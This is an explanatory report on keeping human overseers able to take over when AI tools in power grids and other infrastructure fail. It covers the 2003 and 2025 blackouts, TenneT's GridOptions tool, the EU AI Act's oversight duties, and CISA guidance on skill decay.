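On 14 August 2003, alarm software at a grid company in Ohio failed without any obvious sign. Staff did not realise this for more than an hour, during which three major lines sagged into trees and shut down. Another important line failed at about 4:06 pm, and within seven minutes the collapse had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. The joint American and Canadian investigation concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand might have prevented the blackout. Staff had time to do this but did not know they needed to.

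On 28 April 2025, the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation. The voltage had risen too high. Automatic equipment began disconnecting customers but could not prevent the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when a grid has too little power, but it can push a high voltage even higher.

AI caused neither blackout. In Ohio, people could have taken over successfully if they had known what was happening, so the case supports aviation's findings on silent failures and lost awareness. In Spain, people could have helped only in the half hour before the collapse, when staff were already dealing with unusual swings in the grid.

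### What AI does in the grid control room

Rerouting power by switching is cheap, but there are many ways to do it. If a substation joins eight lines through two sets of metal bars, staff can divide the lines between the bars in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Three such substations together have more than two million combinations. Most are useless or unsafe, but nobody could check them all by hand.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions, developed at the Dutch transmission company TenneT, the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It looks for likely overloads within the next 24 hours and offers several plans for handling them, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Staff choose a plan and carry it out themselves, which puts GridOptions at about level 2 or 3 on the ten-level scale, close to LORD at Maastricht.

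If GridOptions stopped working, staff would usually have hours to find a plan with their ordinary simulation software. The greater risk is that, after years of choosing from its plans, they would be slower to think of their own. The colonoscopy study suggests a similar risk, but nobody appears to have done a comparable study of grid staff.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting staff enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. Smith's route-planning experiment suggests that staff should enter their plans before they see the tool's. The tool also needs to show how uncertain its results are. Its developers have not yet properly measured its reliability and robustness.

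Another design, by Antoine Marot and colleagues, warns grid staff in advance when an AI agent has little confidence in its next actions. This could turn some sudden takeovers into planned ones. It would not help if the agent were confidently wrong, or if the warning system failed as the alarms did in Ohio.

Some grid companies are using AI for work further from live operations. In April 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced that it was working with Google and its sister company Tapestry on tools for handling requests to connect new power stations. As with SMART, a failure of these tools would mostly cause delays.

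More independent control was still a research aim in 2025. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe having AI carry out simple functions by itself while people direct the overall work. If the AI fails, people must be able to take back control down to the finest detail, which raises Bainbridge's problem again. The researchers advise waiting until the present tool has proved reliable, robust and understandable before trying anything more advanced.

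### What a manual fallback would mean for a grid

A grid company that lost its AI advisory system would go back to older software, not to pencil and paper, so it would have to keep that software working and its staff practised in using it.

Without the AI, the grid might also have to carry less power. In the three-line example, suppose AI can find a way to reroute 100 megawatts within minutes of a failure. The company might then allow 900 megawatts instead of 800, if the lines can stand a small overload for that long. When the AI is unavailable, staff have to reduce the flow to 800, much as controllers might cap air traffic, and power stations in the receiving region must be able to supply the other 100 megawatts. If the company closes those stations because they aren't needed while the AI is working, it loses part of its fallback even if its staff keep all their skill.

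Losing the control system would be worse. In December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian distribution companies and remotely opened switches, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. But crews could not have replaced the automatic protection that acts within seconds, so that protection needs an automatic backup.

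### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under Article 14, developers must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, and override it or stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

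A stop button is enough only where operations can safely continue without the AI. Pumps may run safely for hours at their last settings after the AI that adjusts them is stopped, but when software that separates aircraft is stopped, a human controller has to take over the work.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could do it themselves if the AI were unavailable. A company could arguably comply by training its staff well at the start, even if they then went five years without solving an overload unaided. Article 26 also requires users to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs could help show how often staff override the AI, but six months is too short to track a skill that fades over years.

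The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI safety components in only some kinds of infrastructure, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. These are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

| System | Route into the Act | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid, water works | List of high-risk uses | Yes, if the AI is a safety component |
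| Nuclear plant | Not named, but it supplies electricity | Possibly, on the same terms |
| Railway and aviation products | Separate EU laws for each sector | No |

The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes rules under aviation law. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, although controllers' licences already cover much of what Article 26 requires.

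The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools that only improve efficiency or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. GridOptions would be difficult to classify because it helps a company use its lines efficiently, but a bad plan could contribute to a blackout, which would endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. It could be high-risk even if staff made the decisions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission has made clear that human involvement does not rule out that classification.

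The same regulation delayed the duties for AI on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

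High-risk systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system easier to oversee. The regulation also softened the duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must take measures to support staff learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

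### Guidance that names the loss of manual skill

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with partners from five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document addresses skill decay more directly than the AI Act does. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

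The agencies recommend training staff to check AI results against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. They want companies to set thresholds for when to stop using the AI, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual work. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. But all of the advice is voluntary, and it doesn't set a minimum amount of practice, a test of manual skill or how often to repeat such a test.

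In one worked example, an imaginary company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's effectiveness. None of these targets measures the mechanics' skill, so they could lose the ability to recognise a failing generator while the company met all three. A simple check would be to have them assess a few generators each month before seeing the AI's prediction.

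CISA and its partners also say that keeping people in the loop helps maintain human training. The evidence from aviation supports this only if people keep doing the work themselves, rather than just approving it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that anyone who claims to have a "human in the loop" should show what difference the person makes. They cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse where the AI alone was better than people. This suggests that adding a supervisor to good software can make its everyday decisions worse, but the studies did not test takeovers after a failure, so they do not show that a human backup is useless.

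*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes catching a system's errors from taking over when it fails. Someone who can spot a bad switching plan when given ten minutes to check it may still be unable to run the grid after the software stops. A company should therefore say which job it expects the overseer to do.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Air traffic controllers hold licences, qualify on each sector of airspace and train in simulators, and investigators publish detailed reports when things go wrong. Some other industries come close to this standard. Reactor operators must do a minimum amount of practice and take a yearly test, and grid operators in North America need a certificate that they renew through further training. A small water works may have only a few operators and no simulator. If it also has no system for reporting incidents,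 outsiders will not learn how well its staff coped when they had to take over from automation.

Even a large grid company cannot simply copy aviation's training. An airline can use one type of simulator for hundreds of pilots because their aircraft are nearly identical. Each grid has its own lines, power stations and weak points, so a useful simulator has to reproduce that grid and be updated as the grid changes.

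Software updates may matter more in other sectors than in aviation. Aviation regulators examine safety-critical software before it enters service, which tends to slow changes. Elsewhere, a supplier might update an AI model every month. CISA and its partners recommend regular updates because models can become less accurate as conditions change. Gaube and colleagues list shorter development cycles as one thing that makes AI harder to oversee.

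Frequent updates give staff less time to learn where a tool goes wrong. If a tool makes 50 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is bad, staff could see a bad one about every 20 days. They could see about 18 from each version if the tool is updated yearly, but only one or two if it is updated monthly. What they learned from the old version could even mislead them about the new one. After a major update, a company should test both the software and how well its staff work with it.

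Practising work without automation is easier in some sectors than in aviation. A waterworks with full tanks could run by hand for one morning a month, and a railway could let dispatchers replan a quiet line unaided. Staff would usually have time to correct a mistake. Air traffic controllers can practise this way only in light traffic, and grid staff would have to rehearse the most dangerous failures in a simulator.
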